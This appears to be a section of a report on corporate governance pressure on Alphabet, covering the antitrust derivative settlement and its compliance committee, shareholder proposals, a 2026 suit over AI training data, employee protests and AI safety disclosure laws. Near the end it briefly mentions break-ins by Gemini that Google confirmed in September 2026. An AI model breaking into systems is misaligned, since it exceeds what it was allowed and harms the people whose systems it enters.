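The two funds were the Police and Fire Retirement System of the City of Detroit and the Bucks County Employees' Retirement System in Pennsylvania. They first asked for internal records, which Delaware law lets shareholders inspect if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), written by the funds' lawyers, places these requests between February and October 2021. In December the funds sued, alleging that the board had not acted on repeated warnings about anticompetitive conduct in search, advertising and the Google Play app store.

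The court paused the case in April 2022 to see how the government's and other companies' antitrust suits against Google turned out. Meanwhile, Alphabet gave the funds' lawyers more than a million pages that Google had handed to the Texas attorney general. The two sides also spent three full days in mediation with a retired federal judge. By the time they signed the settlement, Google had lost major cases over its app store, search engine and advertising technology, which must have strengthened the funds' position.

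Scott+Scott's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) commits Alphabet to four main changes:

- The board creates a Risk and Compliance Committee and gives it duties that previously belonged to the Audit and Compliance Committee.
- A Trust and Compliance Council of senior vice-presidents, who report directly to the chief executive, meets at least quarterly to support the new committee. A steering committee of vice-presidents supports the council.
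- Alphabet spends at least $500 million on compliance worldwide over up to ten years.
- Google preserves the chat messages of employees whose records it must keep for a lawsuit.

Most of the terms last at least four years from final approval, which Judge Rita Lin gave on 30 September 2025, so the board could dissolve the new committee as early as autumn 2029. Lin entered final judgment on 22 October, and her court kept the power to enforce the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). Alphabet can therefore be taken back to court if it breaks the terms. Investors have no such remedy when the board drops a policy that it cited in a statement opposing a shareholder proposal.

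The directors denied wrongdoing and argued that the funds had no right to sue because they had not shown that asking the board to act first would be futile. The case settled before the court ruled on either point.

The settlement's main terms don't mention AI. Compliance under the settlement does include following AI laws, and Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, told the court that most of the money might go to AI regulation in Europe within two years. The funds' lawyers also discussed AI, but as a competition issue, because they worried that Google would use its dominance in search to push its own AI products on customers. The settlement contains nothing specific about dangerous models.

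### Judge Lin's doubts

Lin (2025) questioned in *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* whether the $500 million was new money. She pointed out that Alphabet had promised to spend that sum in total, not in addition to its existing budget, and asked what it would have spent anyway. Alphabet's lawyers replied in *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (Freshfields, 2025) that they could not give a precise answer because the company did not track all of its compliance spending centrally.

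This made Lin more suspicious. At a hearing in July, she said that a teenager who already gets a $20 allowance would not be impressed by a guaranteed minimum of $15 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025). Feldman then said that Alphabet had spent $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024 on "regulatory readiness", a programme to centralise compliance that he considered the closest comparison.

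The funds' lawyers later described the commitment as nearly four times that three-year total of $129 million, but they were comparing up to ten years of future spending with three years of past spending. At the 2024 rate, Alphabet would have spent $500 million in about six and a half years without any settlement, and the programme covered only part of its compliance work. Lin concluded that the settlement would probably not significantly change total spending.

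The commitment still has some value, because it stops Alphabet from cutting this spending below a fixed minimum. But that minimum is low, at an average of $50 million a year over ten years, less than 0.03 per cent of the capital investment Alphabet expects to make in 2026. The D&O Diary, a blog about lawsuits against directors, points out that Alphabet itself pays, so one could see the settlement as a cost to the company. Alphabet made a similar promise in 2020, when it committed $310 million over ten years to settle shareholder suits over sexual misconduct. Feldman said it had spent nearly all of that in five years.

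Lin's other doubt concerned the founders' control. The funds had alleged that the board ignored warnings because insiders dominated it, yet the settlement seemed designed to bring the board more warnings. Scott+Scott's *Plaintiffs' Response to June 18, 2025 Court Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) replied that direct and regular oversight would help the board engage with future warnings, but this hardly addresses the founders' control.

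Patrick Coughlin, the funds' lead lawyer, gave a better answer at the hearing. He said many problems had never reached the board because product teams made profitable decisions without anyone asking whether they were legal. A committee that receives regular reports can help with that, but it can do much less about directors who hear a warning and ignore it. Lin accepted that it was hard to imagine any reform that would tackle insider control directly. Equal voting rights would do that, but the board can't introduce them without the founders' consent.

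Lawyers on both sides exaggerated when they told Lin that no other large technology company had a board committee like this one. Meta already had one for privacy and product compliance, though its remit was narrower. Lin approved the settlement mainly because of the committee. The funds' lawyers, who had relied heavily on documents from other people's cases, asked for $80 million in fees, and she awarded them $37 million, according to *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask* (Eslinger, 2025).

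### Did shareholder proposals play any part?

SHARE's 2026 proposal on AI oversight came too late to produce the Risk and Compliance Committee, because the two sides in the lawsuit had agreed on all the main terms of their settlement by March 2025. Feldman told Lin that the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit". He had a motive to give the suit full credit, because he wanted her to approve the settlement. But the two sides had argued about the committee for a year and a half, which gives his claim some support.

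The 2023 proposal to review the audit committee is a more plausible influence, because it may have given the funds' lawyers the idea of a separate committee, but no public evidence links the two.

There is better evidence that Alphabet partly adopted an older human rights proposal. The board added civil and human rights to the Audit and Compliance Committee's duties in 2020, the same year shareholders rejected a request for a separate human rights committee. The timing and subject suggest that the proposal contributed, though employees and campaigners were also pressing Google on human rights. The board removed the reference to civil and human rights when it rewrote the charters for the antitrust settlement, which did not specifically require the removal.

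Google's civil rights audit is a weaker example. Shareholders voted down a racial equity audit in 2022, and in March 2023 Google published a civil rights audit by the law firm WilmerHale. Civil rights groups had been asking for one too, and the work may have begun before the vote.

Neither example is mainly about AI. None of the sixteen AI proposals voted on since 2023 is publicly known to have led Alphabet to do what the filers asked.

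### The 2026 suit over training data

On 11 November 2026 a shareholder, Phil Rosen, brought a derivative suit directly about AI. He sued Alphabet's ten directors and three other senior executives in federal court in California. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, reports that Rosen alleges breach of fiduciary duty, unjust enrichment and violations of the rules on proxy statements.

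Rosen alleges that the defendants knowingly let Google train its models on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recordings of people's voices. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) lists alleged sources including Z-Library, a pirate library of books, and LAION-400M, a large collection of images and captions from the web. Rosen also accuses Google of extracting voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech without the written consent that Illinois law requires. He wants damages for Alphabet, the return of executive pay, and effective board oversight of compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law.

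Rosen's lawsuit covers much of the same ground as NLPC's proposal on training data, which investors had rejected five months earlier. NLPC asked the board to report on the risk, while Rosen wants a court to find that the directors broke the law. His claim about proxy statements could matter to other investors because the ban on misleading statements applies to everything in a proxy statement, including the board's replies to proposals on AI.

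Alphabet had not responded by the end of November. One obstacle for Rosen is that he must show that at least five of the ten directors could not fairly decide whether Alphabet should sue. Page, Brin and Pichai would be judging their own conduct, but the board classes the other seven as independent. Rosen must show that at least two of those seven could not decide fairly, and naming them as defendants isn't enough to show that.

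Rosen must also show bad faith, because Delaware companies can and usually do protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness. The pension funds could point to court rulings that Google had broken antitrust law, but Rosen has no comparable ruling on Google's AI training. His claim about pirated data looks strongest, because a judge has distinguished between books that Anthropic bought and books it took from pirate libraries.

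Rosen's argument about share buybacks involves the largest sum but may be his weakest. Alphabet spent $169.6 billion buying back 1.147 billion of its shares between April 2023 and November 2025, and he alleges that it overpaid because investors did not know about the legal risks. It paid an average of about $148 a share, less than half the price in June 2026. Rosen also cites a copyright suit from July 2023 as a warning to the directors, but investors could read about that suit too.

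Delaware changed its corporate law in March 2025. This could affect the case, even though it is in California, because Delaware law governs the duties of Alphabet's directors. The main changes protect deals in which a director or controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. These changes probably don't help the defendants, because training an AI model is not such a deal. The law also strengthened the presumption that directors are independent if the board has found that they meet stock exchange standards. If the court applies that presumption here, Rosen will find it harder to discredit the two extra directors he needs.

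Another change mostly limits shareholders to inspecting formal documents, such as minutes and board papers. This would make it harder for future investors to find out what managers knew about an AI risk but never told the board. These changes did not apply to the pension funds' suit because it was already pending.

Another shareholder, Oklahoma's pension system for law enforcement officers, has also sued Alphabet's leaders over years of privacy violations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026). Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a suit against Apple's directors much like Rosen's. Such suits usually follow a scandal or a wave of other litigation, so they are better at punishing known failures than at preventing new ones.

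### Meetings, protest votes and share sales

Private meetings have achieved little that outsiders can see. The most likely exception is Google's decision to abandon FLoC, its planned replacement for tracking cookies, but SHARE was only one of several critics of the plan. Alphabet later refused to meet the investors who wanted an assessment of its ads, and the coalition that sought a meeting in 2026 about government customers has not announced any concession. Large asset managers may have had more success in private, but neither side would necessarily publish the result.

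Votes against directors have not removed anyone. In 2026 the Class B shares lifted John Hennessy's support from an estimated 54 per cent of outside votes to about 85 per cent overall, and the share structure that investors were probably protesting against did not change. The 2025 protest over Larry Page's attendance may have had a small effect. Opposition to him almost disappeared a year later, presumably because he had attended more meetings, though he might have done so anyway.

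Selling the shares is even less likely to work. Another investor buys them, and Alphabet loses no money. The members of the 2026 coalition held about six million shares directly, fewer than are usually traded in a day. Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), estimated that divestment raises a company's cost of capital too little to affect its investment decisions. A boycott might have mattered more in June 2026, when Alphabet was raising money from new investors, but the company found enough buyers to enlarge the sale. An investor who sells also gives up the right to file proposals or bring a derivative suit.

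### Staff protest

Employees have had more influence on Google's AI work than shareholders have. In 2018, employees protested against Project Maven, and some resigned. The protest led Google to let the Pentagon contract expire and to publish its original AI Principles. The evidence that the protest caused these decisions is strong, because Google acted within weeks and its managers were answering employees' objections at the time. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace and can easily move to a competitor, which gives them leverage that the founders' votes can't override.

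Employees' power to change Alphabet's conduct seems to have weakened. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus and kept the contract. The next month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts, without any known result. The employees' main achievement, the list of AI applications that Google would not pursue, lasted less than seven years.

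### Disclosure laws

Laws now require some of the disclosure that shareholders failed to obtain. The EU's Digital Services Act made Google assess the risks of its advertising systems while investors were losing votes on a similar request. Since January 2026, California has required part of what NLPC wanted. Developers of generative AI must publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

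Other laws go further and address the most capable models, which no proposal at Alphabet has done. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Google already had a framework but was free to ignore or quietly rewrite it. Now it must explain any significant change within 30 days.

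SB 53 would make it harder for Google to repeat a delay like the one in publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. But the law exempts releases mainly meant for testing, and Google might describe another experimental version that way. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it could miss a dangerous model that was trained more efficiently.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and also requires published safety frameworks. These reports go to state officials, so shareholders may never see them. California's definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and might not include the break-ins by Gemini that Google confirmed in September 2026.

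The fines are small for a company of Alphabet's size, at up to $1 million per violation in California and the same for a first violation in New York. But a state attorney general can now sue a developer that misleads the public about its safety work. Investors can also compare what Google publishes under these laws with the board's statements opposing their proposals.
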